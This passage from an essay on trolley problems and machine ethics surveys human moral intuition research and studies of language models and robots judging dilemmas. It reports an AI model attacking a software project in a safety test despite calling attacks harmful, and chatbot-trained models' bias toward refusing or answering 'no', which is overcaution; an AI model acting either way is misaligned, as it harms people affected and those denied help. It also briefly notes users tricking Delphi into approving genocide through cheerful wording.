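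In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, Greene (2017) agrees that intuitions can come from sophisticated learning, and he no longer attributes the reaction to Footbridge to a dedicated moral module. He disagrees with Railton about what happens when experience is a poor guide. Good intuitions require training cases that resemble those one will face, and feedback that reflects what one really values. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but not on the ice in Manitoba.

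Greene thinks Footbridge fails the first requirement. Like Sunstein, he thinks the horror of violence is sound in ordinary life but misleads people in a story where violence is stipulated to have a good result. However flexibly people formed the intuition, it is inflexible when they use it. They can overrule their horror at pushing the man, but they can't make it go away. Greene imagines a philosophical rat that keeps pressing the lever after it has lost interest in food, and explains that it does so out of duty.

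The dispute is therefore partly about whether the reaction comes from a stored value or from a model. Greene accepts that some intuitions may come from unconscious models, but he expects these to be rigid too. For example, if the grammar of English changed overnight, sentences that followed the new rules would still sound wrong to English speakers the next day.

A simple aversion to pushing does not easily explain one of Railton's cases. A terrorist with a bomb is about to board a bus, and the only way to save everyone on it is to push an innocent person into him, so that both fall away from the bus and die in the explosion. Greene reports that most people in Railton's informal surveys approved. The push involves personal force and uses someone as a means, so unless that person would have died anyway, the formula H × N × (P + F) gives it the same score as Footbridge. Greene replies that the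 push may still feel bad and that the context makes the feeling easier to override. That is possible, but it makes his account harder to test, since he could say the same of any push that people accept.

*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) shows that people can revise how much they rely on moral rules. In its experiment, 2,328 participants faced a series of realistic dilemmas between following a moral rule and weighing costs and benefits, and saw the consequences after each choice. Over 13 choices, they shifted towards whichever approach was producing better results. This is the flexibility Railton describes, but it depended on feedback, which people don't get in the footbridge dilemma.

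Greene's argument implies that a machine trained on examples of ordinary violence should correctly judge pushes from platforms, cliffs and ladders, because those pushes cause the same kind of harm as its training examples. It is likely to misjudge cases where the usual connection between pushing and harm is reversed, as in Rescue Push, unless its training includes rescues.

### Networks trained on verdicts

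In 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini tried this kind of learning on a small scale. He trained a simple neural network on short descriptions of one person killing another or letting them die, with details such as a motive of revenge or self-defence. Each description came with a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable. Guarini wanted to test moral particularism, the view that people can judge cases well without general principles. The network classified many new cases sensibly without being given any principles. Guarini still thought principles play a part when someone reconsiders a case and changes the verdict.

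The descriptions given to his network already named the act and the motive, so it did not have to work out from a story who intended what. Delphi, a language model that Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, accepted ordinary English. It was trained on about 1.7 million human judgements of everyday situations, and a journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Delphi could combine details that change a verdict. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong.

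People agreed with roughly 92% of Delphi's answers on test questions. But soon after its release, users got it to approve of genocide by adding that it would make everybody happy. Cheerful wording usually accompanies harmless acts, and the model had apparently given the wording too much weight. Delphi also learned from the opinions of particular people, which raises Greene's second requirement. If the people who supply the judgments share a prejudice, even a network that learns perfectly from them will learn that prejudice.

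### Learning the wrong feature

Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm argued in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) that a machine that learns ethics from examples may pick up a pattern the examples share by coincidence, and then apply it where the coincidence no longer holds. In a much-repeated story, probably a legend, the US Army trained a network to spot tanks in photographs. It did very well, but someone then noticed that the photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and the others from sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

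At least four features that a learner might pick up separate Footbridge from Switch. The other test cases pull these features apart:

| Case | The story says "push" | Someone falls from a height | The agent's muscles move the victim | The plan needs an effect on a person that gravely harms them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | No | No | No | No |
| Footbridge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trapdoor | No | Yes | No | Yes |
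| Loop | No | No | No | Yes, on Thomson's test |
| Collide | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rescue Push | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A high score on ordinary test questions would not show which feature the machine had learned. Suppose 1,000 test stories come from the same source as the training stories, and in 980 of them the word "push" is present if the plan depends on harming someone and absent if it doesn't. A machine that checks only for the word will score 98%.

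Better evidence would come from stories in which the features point to different verdicts. The tester could retell Footbridge without the word "push", or keep the word and have the man pushed to safety. The machine's verdict should stay the same in the first story and change in the second. The tester could also leave one kind of case out of the training, such as everything involving a fall, and then ask about a robot that holds a swimmer in front of a drifting boat to protect five others. If the machine has learned that it may not use people as obstacles, it should judge this forbidden, even though nobody falls and there are no tracks.

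To use these tests, the engineer has to decide which feature the machine should learn, and human verdicts don't settle that. People respond to personal force as well as to harm as a means, and most approve of acting in Loop and the sensor case. A machine that learned their verdicts accurately would therefore respond to both features. An engineer who wanted it to follow the doctrine of double effect would have to label those two cases in the training data against the majority's verdict.

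## How current language models and robots handle such cases

Today's language models learn by predicting huge amounts of text, and companies then train them further to behave as a chatbot should. That text almost certainly includes many discussions of Footbridge. A model can therefore give the usual verdict and reason without having a rule that would also apply to the case of the woman on the ladder.

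### Answers to the standard cases

Himmelreich (2026) put Switch and Footbridge to four OpenAI models in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* Only two of them, o3 and o3-mini, reason at length before answering. Himmelreich gave each model each of four wordings 100 times. The table shows the percentage of answers that approved of pushing the man.

| Model | Names the dilemma, asks "Should I?" | Same, with "No" offered before "Yes" | Describes the scene | Asks if pushing is morally permissible |
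|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

All four models approved of pulling the lever in Switch at least 94% of the time when the question described the scene or asked whether the act was permissible. GPT-4o therefore separates the two cases more sharply than people do, since about half of the Moral Machine's visitors would push the man. The other three models don't answer Footbridge consistently. The figures for o3-mini in the first column are low because it refused to answer 86% of the time, not because it disapproved.

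GPT-4o-mini's 92% is also hard to interpret. In Switch, it still answered "Yes" when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "Yes" and "No". GPT-4o's approval of pulling the lever, under the first wording, fell from 30% to 14% in nine days with the same prompt and model version. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed something in the software around the model. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" can change a model's answers.

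*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that five newer frontier models also disagreed about Footbridge and appealed to different moral theories. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 called the push impermissible because it would use the stranger merely as a means, and contrasted this with redirecting an existing threat. Most people in the study by Hauser and colleagues could not give such a justification for their own verdicts. But a model trained on philosophy papers can be expected to give one, whether or not it describes what led to the verdict.

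Some of the apparent disapproval of pushing depends on how researchers count refusals. *CORDA* treats a refusal as a choice to do nothing, on the grounds that doing nothing has foreseeable consequences. By that method, 98% of o3-mini's answers to Himmelreich's first wording would count as against the push, although only 12% were "No".

### Saying no twice

A model that tends to recommend doing nothing will refuse to push the man because of that tendency, which has little to do with him. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested for this tendency in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* by giving 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems about cooperation to 285 Americans and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The dilemmas were realistic ones, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s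 moral advice* that the models recommended inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. The models tended to answer no when asked whether to leave the call and help, and also when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help. People showed no such bias. Cheung and colleagues then compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found both biases in the version trained as a chatbot, but not in the version trained only to predict text. Training a model to behave well may therefore have produced some of the reluctance that looks like moral restraint.

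A larger test, *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, October 2026), uses pairs of stories in which doing nothing leads to opposite results. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer and left it in agony. In the first story, a friend will put the deer down if the driver says so. In the second, the friend will put it down unless the driver objects. Someone who thinks the deer should die answers "yes" when asked whether the driver should tell the friend to do it, and "no" when asked whether the driver should object. Answering "no" to both leaves the deer alive in the first story and dead in the second.

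The test has 218 such pairs. These are some of the results:

| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome preferred in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 0.5% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |

Lee and colleagues chose the pairs because a language model gave conflicting judgments about them when it reasoned in turn as a utilitarian, a Kantian and three other kinds of moralist. This selection makes the rates worse than they would be on ordinary dilemmas. With randomly selected stories, the average rate of double refusals fell from 17% to 7.5% across the four newer models and GPT-4o, which was tested alongside them.

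Asking the models to reason helped with one prompt but not another. When Lee and colleagues told eight models to think step by step, the average rate of "no" to both fell from 30% to 14%, though "yes" to both rose from 6% to 14%. Telling the models to imagine the reversed story before answering raised the rate of "no" to both to 57%. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that commits to inaction at the start will then rationalise it.

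The same reversal works for Footbridge. Suppose a friend is about to push the man and will do so unless you intervene. If a model answers "no" to pushing because the man would die, it should answer "yes" to stopping the friend. But two refusals aren't always a mistake. Someone who agrees with Foot that the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to help could refuse to push and also decline to stop the friend, because the five would then die. Lee and colleagues would record this as bias. A tester also needs cases such as Switch, where the prohibition doesn't apply and acting saves lives, to tell whether a model is following a prohibition on its own acts or is merely passive. The models in Himmelreich's study usually did act there.

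### Causal structure or a familiar story

The best-known attempt to move beyond trolley problems is OffTheRails, a set of 400 stories. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) began with two causal diagrams, one in which an action leads to a harm that then leads to something good, and one in which the action leads separately to both. They used GPT-4 to turn the diagrams into 50 scenarios about ordinary life, each in eight versions. In one scenario, an architect called Noor can improve a park's facilities, but the work will deprive residents of the park for a while. The versions differ in whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether Noor causes it or fails to prevent a colleague from causing it.

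Fränken and colleagues tested ten of the scenarios on 100 people, GPT-4 and Claude 2. When the harm was a means to an end, all three rated the action as less permissible and the agent as more likely to have intended the harm. For people, the effect on permissibility was small, at 0.09 on the rating scale, compared with 0.24 for whether the harm was avoidable. The models' ratings correlated with people's, but more weakly for intention than for permissibility, partly because the models often gave a neutral answer or the lowest possible rating.

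This is some evidence that the models had learned more than the trolley stories. But the stories about means contain the words "As a means to", so a model could get the pattern right by reacting to that phrase. GPT-4 also had trouble writing the stories. When asked for both kinds at once, it did not reliably keep means and side effects apart, so the researchers had to request each kind separately and check the results. A model can evidently rate a distinction that someone has spelled out and still fail to construct it. Both models are several generations old, and newer ones may not have this trouble, but the phrase "As a means to" would affect a test of any model.

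The reverse approach keeps the trolley and varies how the agent diverts it. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) did this with a small model from Meta, using 15 versions of the story. In one, the agent pushes a concrete barrier onto the tracks to deflect the trolley, and the model's response was that pushing it was the right thing to do, with a confidence of 9 out of 10. Its response was equally favorable when the agent broke a laser beam by hand. So the word "push" does not by itself make this model refuse, at least when the agent is pushing a concrete barrier.

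A model may recognize an experiment from its training data even when the story is well disguised. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models imitate the participants in classic psychology experiments, checks for this in two ways. It rewrites the materials, replacing names and places with general descriptions, and it asks the model to identify the study. Rewriting made little difference to the reported results. Two models usually identified a famous game about trust but still failed to reproduce how people play it. None of these studies is a trolley case, but both checks would suit Footbridge.

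The controls rule out different explanations:

| Change to the test | Explanation it can rule out | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the question or relabel the options | The model reacts to the format | Himmelreich; Oh and Demberg |
| Reverse what happens if the agent does nothing | The model prefers inaction | Cheung and colleagues; Lee and colleagues |
| Keep the causal diagram and change the story | The model recalls the trolley | Fränken and colleagues |
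| Keep the story and change the mechanism | The model reacts to "push" or "lever" | *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation* |
| Ask the model to name the experiment | The model recognises its source | *HumanStudy-Bench* |

Each study leaves at least one of these explanations open. Together, the studies are evidence that models often judge Switch and Footbridge differently, as people do, and that some respond to harm as a means in unfamiliar stories. They don't establish that a model works out for itself whether a plan depends on harming someone. To show that, a tester would have to combine the controls and use stories that don't state what is a means to what.

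*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) tested 19 models on dilemmas in over 100 languages and found that most agreed only weakly with people. Its dilemmas, modelled on the Moral Machine's self-driving cars, vary who dies by age, fitness, social status or species, but not whether the plan depends on someone's death, so testing in more languages would not fill this gap.

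### When the dilemma arrives as a picture

*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what a robot would need. Its generator can independently vary whether an agent uses personal force, whether the harm is a means to an end, and whether the agent benefits. It produced over 84,000 examples from 23 dilemmas and many kinds of victim. Six models received each dilemma as text, as a picture in the style of a video game, or as the model's own written description of the picture.

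With only the text, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B was less willing to act when the harm was a means. The effect was −0.42 in log odds, which would lower an even chance of acting to about 40%. It shrank to −0.24 when the model worked from its own description of the picture, and disappeared (+0.06) when the model had the picture itself. GPT-4o-mini showed no significant effect with text, but with pictures it was slightly more willing to act when the harm was a means (+0.15).

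The pictures also made Llama less sensitive to the number of lives at stake. With text, its probability of acting rose from about 0.1, when acting would kill ten to save one, to 0.6, when acting would kill one to save ten. With pictures, it stayed between 0.30 and 0.35. Another model, LLaVA, went from almost never acting with text to almost always acting with pictures, whatever the numbers.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to companies doing most of their safety training on text. Not every model failed in this way. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash weighed the numbers more consistently across the three formats, and the larger of two Qwen models was more consistent than the smaller, so the problem may lessen as models improve. But the test was easier than real life in one respect, because the picture included a written account of the dilemma, which the models could read with over 95% accuracy.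 A robot on a real bridge would have to work out from the scene alone that a man's body could stop a trolley.

A rule about harming people can work only while the machine recognizes the man as a person, and it may fail to do so. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, cites the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 as she wheeled her bicycle across a road. Its software had switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and some other object.

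### Robots with written constitutions

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether the models that control robots recognise danger in scenes that nobody listed in advance. Engineers have long built robots that avoid collisions, but ASIMOV tests "semantic safety", which depends on knowing what things are and what they do to people. For example, a robot that places a cup of bleach beside a cup of water creates a danger even if it touches no one.

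*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) uses text and image generators to turn pictures of real places and hospital injury reports into examples of undesirable situations, without waiting for robots to hurt people. The injury reports help with rare events because they record many accidents that a programmer would never think of.

In the same work, a language model writes rules of conduct for robots based on such examples. These rules form a robot constitution, which another model uses to judge whether an action is acceptable. An automatic process then amends the rules. For instance, it might amend a rule against pushing people to allow the shove in Rescue Push. The amendments raised agreement with human judgements for some constitutions written by people and some written by models.

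With the best generated constitution, models agreed with people on 84.3% of the benchmark, more than with any human-written constitution or with none. They still differed from people on nearly one judgement in six, and an engineer can't tell from the percentage alone whether those errors are harmless overcaution or missed dangers.

Google also used examples of this kind to train Gemini Robotics-ER, a model that reasons about physical space for robots. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) scores models by how often their judgments of safe or unsafe match people's, and the robot model did about as well as the general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash. Much of the ability to spot danger therefore seems to come from general training.

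A later version, ASIMOV-2.0, covers more kinds of injury and adds generated videos and tasks about physical limits. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes it together with the robots' other safeguards. The model is meant to assess safety risks before it acts, and simpler systems underneath it handle tasks such as avoiding collisions.

ASIMOV comes closest to testing whether a machine can recognise a dangerous push from what it sees. A robot that does well on it would probably refuse to tip the woman off the ladder, since falls from ladders are a common cause of injury. But it could refuse only because she would get hurt. For the same reason, it should also refuse to divert a runaway load onto a side track towards one worker, as in Switch. Labelling an action safe or unsafe doesn't record whether the plan depends on the harm, and it doesn't help the robot choose when every option is unsafe.

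The collision system has a different weakness. If it keeps the robot's arm from striking anyone, it in effect enforces the ban on direct physical violence, so it fails in Rescue Push and Trapdoor as that rule does.

### A few firm prohibitions and a lot of judgement

Companies also publish documents that set out how their models should behave in general. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 lists a few things Claude must never do, whatever the instructions or arguments, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties or producing sexual material involving children. Almost everything else is left to Claude's judgement. Claude is meant to consider, among other things, how severe and reversible a harm would be, how many people it would affect, whether they have consented, and how directly Claude would be responsible.

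Claude's firm prohibitions have the same form as the refusal to push. They limit what Claude does and don't require it to prevent others from doing the same, so Claude can always keep all of them by declining to act. A larger benefit does not override them. But they don't include killing one man to save five, so a robot running on Claude would have to handle Footbridge by judgement, weighing the number of people affected, which favours the push, against consent and direct responsibility.

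OpenAI's Model Spec has moved in a similar direction. In October 2026, the company reorganised it around five values, which apply within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists these values as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed style guidance and argued that more capable models need judgement for situations their instructions don't cover. If minimising harm only meant minimising deaths, it would mean pushing the man. A refusal to push would therefore have to come from another value, a boundary or a more complex idea of harm.

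In this way, both companies have declined to write most of morality as rules that a machine checks one by one. They reserve such rules for acts they are willing to forbid without exception. This avoids the brittleness of a long list, but it also means that someone has to test the model to find out how it will judge a new case.

### What a score on dilemmas measures

LaCroix thinks that researchers who use dilemmas for such tests are making a category mistake. A benchmark consists of a set of problems and a measure of success, and the measure needs correct answers. These exist for a task like recognising cats in photographs, but moral dilemmas are designed to have no agreed answers. Researchers therefore use what most people say in surveys instead, and report how closely a machine matches the respondents as if it were a measure of how ethical the machine is.

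According to LaCroix, philosophers vary a trolley case until people's intuitions change, and then look for what made the difference. If someone judges Switch and Footbridge differently, that feature may explain why. It doesn't follow that anyone who judges otherwise has made an error. LaCroix considers the reply that there are no moral facts and that social acceptance is the best available standard. He allows that survey data would then be the right measure, but complains that researchers often present the data as more than a measure of social acceptance. He also fears that a company could advertise a car as ethical because it did well on a standard set of trolley problems.

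LaCroix's objection is sound against a test that treats majority opinion as the truth about Footbridge, but it has less force against most of the studies described here. Lee and colleagues look for inconsistency between two answers and don't say which outcome is better. *CORDA* gives the model a ranked list of rules and checks whether the model follows it. An engineer who has already decided that a robot may not use people as obstacles can use trolley cases to test whether the robot obeys. The objection then applies to the engineer's earlier decision, which a benchmark can't settle.

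Other critics object that a model's verdicts alone show too little about its moral competence. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, describe a "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, and recommend tests designed to expose the imitation. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue that most tests use ready-made stories that point out the morally important features, and that too few test whether a model notices that it needs more information. The footbridge case is an extreme example of both faults. In the story, the man's body is certain to stop the trolley and nothing else can. A robot on a real bridge should doubt both claims and would have good reason to look for another way to stop the trolley, such as a brake.

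### Judging an act wrong and not doing it

A model may answer a question about pushing correctly and still push. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes replaying a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a software project. In the replays, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

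A model can also hold back for the wrong reason. In most tests, the permitted option is also the kinder one, so nobody can tell whether a model is respecting the rule or avoiding the harm. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), which examines whether models act on their own moral judgements, includes 270 scenarios in which obeying a rule hurts somebody. The model can wait for written approval while an absent third party suffers a loss, or it can openly break the rule, with no gain to itself, and prevent the loss. In these scenarios, the models held back as the rule required, even though this allowed the harm.

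An engineer therefore has to test a robot's actions as well as its answers to moral questions. In a simulator, the engineer can give the robot a task and leave it to detect that knocking someone over would prevent a worse accident, without telling it that the situation is a moral test. The trials should also include Rescue Push, because a robot that keeps still in both cases may have learned only that it must not touch people.

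## Exceptions, and whether a finite rule can cover them

A robot that refuses to use people as obstacles should still push a man out of a trolley's path. Other pushes are acceptable too, and each seems to need its own clause in the rule.

The coded version of McMahan's rule sets the threshold for added risk of grave harm at 1%. It already includes one addition, the comparison with doing nothing, to handle Rescue Push. Suppose a film director pushes a stuntman off a bridge for a scene that needs the fall. The stuntman has agreed to it, but the fall has a 5% chance of injuring him badly, so the rule forbids the push. The rule therefore needs a clause about consent, and another for a woman who pushes a man off the bridge because he is trying to throw her over. It may also need one for very high stakes, since many people who wouldn't push one man to save five would push him to prevent a million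 deaths.

| Permitted push | Clause | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue Push | Unless he would otherwise be worse off | How sure must the agent be? |
| Stuntman | Unless he consents | Does he know the risk, and could he have refused? |
| Self-defence | Unless he is attacking someone | Who started it, and would a lighter shove do? |
| A million deaths | Unless enough lives depend on it | How many are enough? |

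The clause for Rescue Push also has an unintended effect. Suppose the bridge in Footbridge is about to collapse and will kill the man whatever anyone does. Pushing him adds nothing to his risk of death (1 − 1 = 0), so the rule lets the agent use him to stop the trolley. Anyone who thinks that is wrong will want a further clause. If there is always another clause to add, no program can contain the whole rule.

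### Why the clauses might never end

The philosopher John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that moral competence can't be codified. However carefully people wrote down their moral outlook as rules, he thought, they would meet cases where applying the rules mechanically seemed wrong to them. He challenged the assumption that anyone who judges consistently must be following a formula, using an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to add 2, gets to 1,000, continues with 1,004 and 1,008, and believes he is going on in the same way. The instruction alone doesn't prevent this. Other people continue differently because they share a sense of what counts as the same, and McDowell thought moral judgement rests on a similar shared sense.

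This weakens one reason for expecting a code but doesn't show that no code exists. A calculator gets the same results as we do when it adds 2, whatever our own ability to add depends on.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a more practical reason in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of rules open texture. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Nobody has had to choose between a quiet park and the children's fun until someone brings a toy car. Better drafting therefore can't supply the missing clause, because someone still has to make that choice. Hart did not conclude that rules are useless, writing that "a rule that ends with the word 'unless…' is still a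 rule".

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, attacks the part of the rule that comes before "unless". In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) he argues that a feature that counts against one act may count for another. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if you learn that they stole it from a library. Likewise, if a drop will frighten a man, that counts against pushing him off a ledge, but it counts in favour of the drop on a fairground ride, where he has paid to be frightened. If every feature behaves like this, a rule can't start by assuming that harm always counts against an act.

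Muehlhauser and Helm explain why this matters more for machines than for people. Rules sometimes conflict or fail to cover a situation, and a machine that takes them literally has no common sense to fall back on. They cite a theory under which someone who has promised to meet you for lunch is forbidden to stop and save the victim of a car crash. Philosophers have found unwelcome results of this kind in every moral theory so far. This is a good reason to distrust any new short rule, though it doesn't prove that every such rule will fail.

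### Defaults, weights and clauses that repeat

Computer scientists have long dealt with rules that have exceptions. In 1980 Raymond Reiter published a logic in which a program concludes that a bird can fly unless it has information to the contrary. If it learns that the bird is a penguin, it withdraws the conclusion. A rule against pushing could work the same way, applying by default unless the program had evidence of a listed exception, such as consent or rescue. The program wouldn't have to rule out every imaginable exception before applying the rule.

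The philosopher John Horty used a logic of this kind to answer Dancy in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012). Dancy had imagined a drug that makes blue things look red, so that looking red is no longer a reason to think a thing is red. Horty starts with the default that things that look red are red, then adds a second default that switches off the first when someone has taken the drug. A reason can therefore change its force from case to case while the program stays finite. The borrowed book can be handled the same way, with the rule "return it unless the lender stole it." Dancy can reply that this "unless" will need exceptions of its own, but whether the exceptions ever end was the original question, and showing that reasons can change direction doesn't settle it.

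W. D. Ross avoided lists of exceptions. In *The Right and the Good* (1930) he named a handful of duties, including keeping promises, helping others and not harming them. Each always counts, but another may outweigh it, so helping at the car crash can outweigh keeping the lunch date without a special clause. Ross thought you should keep a promise that does someone 1,000 units of good even if breaking it would do someone else 1,001, but not if breaking it would do vastly more. He gave no formula for the weights and left the decision to judgement. A programmer would have to replace that judgement with numbers or with something learned from examples.

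The sheer number of possible cases is not an obstacle. A finite program can give unlimited verdicts, just as a finite grammar produces unlimited sentences, because some of its rules apply to their own results. Here is a crude rule for self-defence and the defence of others:

a push is wrong unless it stops a wrongful push

Suppose Ann is about to push Ben, who is about to push Carl, who is about to push Dan, who is doing nothing. Carl's push is wrong. Ben's push is permitted because it would stop Carl's, so Ann's push, which would stop Ben's, is wrong. The rule that a push is wrong unless it would stop a wrong push also works for a chain of a hundred people. It doesn't help with Hart's problem, where nobody has yet decided what the answer should be.

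A rule that uses difficult concepts is also easily mistaken for one that needs endless clauses. "Unless he consents" is only three words long, but consent is hard to recognise, since it might be a nod, a signature, or a yes from someone afraid of losing his job. No finite program could handle endless clauses, but a program can learn a concept that nobody can define, as image classifiers learned to recognise cats.

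Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, divide the work this way. They treat a machine's decisions as plans of the form "if the facts are such-and-such, do A", and write ethical principles in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. For each plan, the principles yield a statement that must be true for the plan to be ethical, and machine learning helps judge whether it is true. For the stunt, a principle of autonomy might yield the statement that the man has agreed to this fall. They don't use machine learning to derive the principles, because how people behave doesn't establish how they ought to behave.

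This works well for a question like whether someone is attacking, but less well for whether force is proportionate or consent is free, because answering those already takes moral judgement. McDowell could say that the part nobody can codify has moved inside the concept. A network might still learn the concept, but then nobody could read the whole rule in the code.

### How people decide that a rule may be broken

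The psychologist Sydney Levine and her colleagues have studied how people recognise exceptions they have never met before. One way people do this is by asking what the rule is for. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) describes a summer camp that bans "cannonballing", or jumping into the pool curled up in a ball. Some of the 149 participants read that the ban kept splashes off the children's art, and others read that it kept noise from distracting the children. One girl is so small that her jumps are silent, though they still make a big splash. Among participants told that the ban protected the art, only 32% said she could jump.

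People consider what is at stake as well as the rule's purpose. When the ban was meant to limit noise, 70% would let a child jump in to escape a bee. In a study of queues with 403 participants, 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order first, but only 5% would do the same for a traveller whose flight leaves in three hours.

When judging an act, people also imagine everyone doing it. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, told 608 participants about a lake where 20 holidaymakers fish. A new hook catches far more fish, but if more than seven people use it, the fish will die out. John wants to use it and knows that nobody else will, so he will do no damage. In one version, the others aren't interested in the hook. In the other, they would all like to use it but have decided against it for the sake of the fish. John's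 act has the same effect in both, yet 76% of people found it acceptable in the first version and 44% in the second.

Levine and colleagues model this with a formula:

P(acceptable) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(τ × (U(0) − U(n)) + β))

Here *n* is the number of people who would use the hook if they felt free to, and U(n) is how well things go if they all do. The number τ sets how much the outcome matters, and β is a general leaning towards yes or no. With τ = 1 and β = 0, the chance of a "yes" is 88% if all of them using the hook would make things better by 2 units, and 12% if it would make things worse by 2. When the researchers later varied the numbers for each participant, only 27% changed their answers, while the other 73% gave the same verdict throughout, mostly that John could use the hook. So some people do judge this way, but they are a minority even in a story designed to bring it out.

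The third method is to imagine what the people affected would agree to. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a stranger who offers a man called Hank money to damage his neighbour's property. The offers ranged from $100 to $1 million, and in one version the stranger instead threatened to kill Hank's son. The damage ranged from painting a mailbox blue to demolishing the house. Each of the 360 participants saw one offer with all ten kinds of damage, and another 100 people said how much compensation they would want if each were done to their own property. Approval rose with the offer and fell with the compensation people would demand, as we would expect if participants were asking whether the neighbour would take the deal. However, about 60% of participants rejected every case they saw.

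Adding up costs and benefits could produce much the same pattern, so Levine and colleagues ran a second study. In this one, Hank can earn $1 million by painting the house of a stranger, Steve, whom he can't reach. If people cared only about doing the most good, they would have Hank take the money and give it to charity, but just 1.8% of 163 participants chose this. About 42% would have him accept and pay Steve, and 42% would have him refuse.

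Other experiments also find that people differ in their methods. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025), a review of this research, describes a later study of the neighbour's house. About a third of participants were best described as using only rules, a third as using only imagined bargains, and the remaining third as switching to bargaining when more was at stake. A machine built to copy how humans make exceptions would have to copy one of these groups or some mixture of them.

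### What the man on the bridge would agree to

A rule that permits a push when the person pushed has agreed, or would agree if asked, covers several of the permitted pushes without a separate clause for each. The stuntman did agree, and the man in Rescue Push presumably would, as would an unconscious crash victim who needs an operation to live. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues cite evidence that young children accept a small harm to someone if it prevents a greater harm to the same person.

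Bargaining also explains the refusal in Footbridge. In the theory these researchers draw on, people accept a deal only if it leaves them better off than no deal. The push would save the five but kill the man, so he would refuse. But he has the same reason to refuse if the push would save a million people, unless he cares enough about them to give up his life. So a bargain over the particular case doesn't produce the exception that many people want.

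The answer changes if people bargain before they know what position they will occupy, which is how John Rawls proposed that they should choose principles. If six people had to choose a rule before learning which of them would be on the bridge, each would have a 5/6 chance of surviving under a rule that allowed the push and a 1/6 chance under a rule that forbade it. Self-interest would then favour pushing even to save five. What people would agree to in Footbridge therefore has two opposite answers, depending on when they bargain, and a programmer has to decide which bargain the machine should use.

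Real bargains also favour whoever can most easily walk away. Le Pargneux and Cushman tested 12 everyday scenarios, such as two colleagues deciding who should be dropped off first from a shared taxi, and found that moral judgements favoured the person with more bargaining power. A machine that copied these judgements would give the least protection to people with the fewest alternatives. Levine, Chater and colleagues admit that many people think those with little or no bargaining power still have basic rights.

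Their theory answers the worry about endless clauses differently, by treating many rules as saved results of earlier bargains, which spare people from negotiating every time. A rule against robbing one particular woman in a floral dress on 7 May would never go wrong, but it would hardly ever be useful. "Don't do anything!" always applies and is usually wrong. A useful rule lies between these extremes and will sometimes be wrong, so people keep it short and renegotiate, at least in their heads, when following it would go badly enough. On this view, nobody needs to write down all the exceptions. A machine could have a short rule and a procedure for overriding it, both finite.

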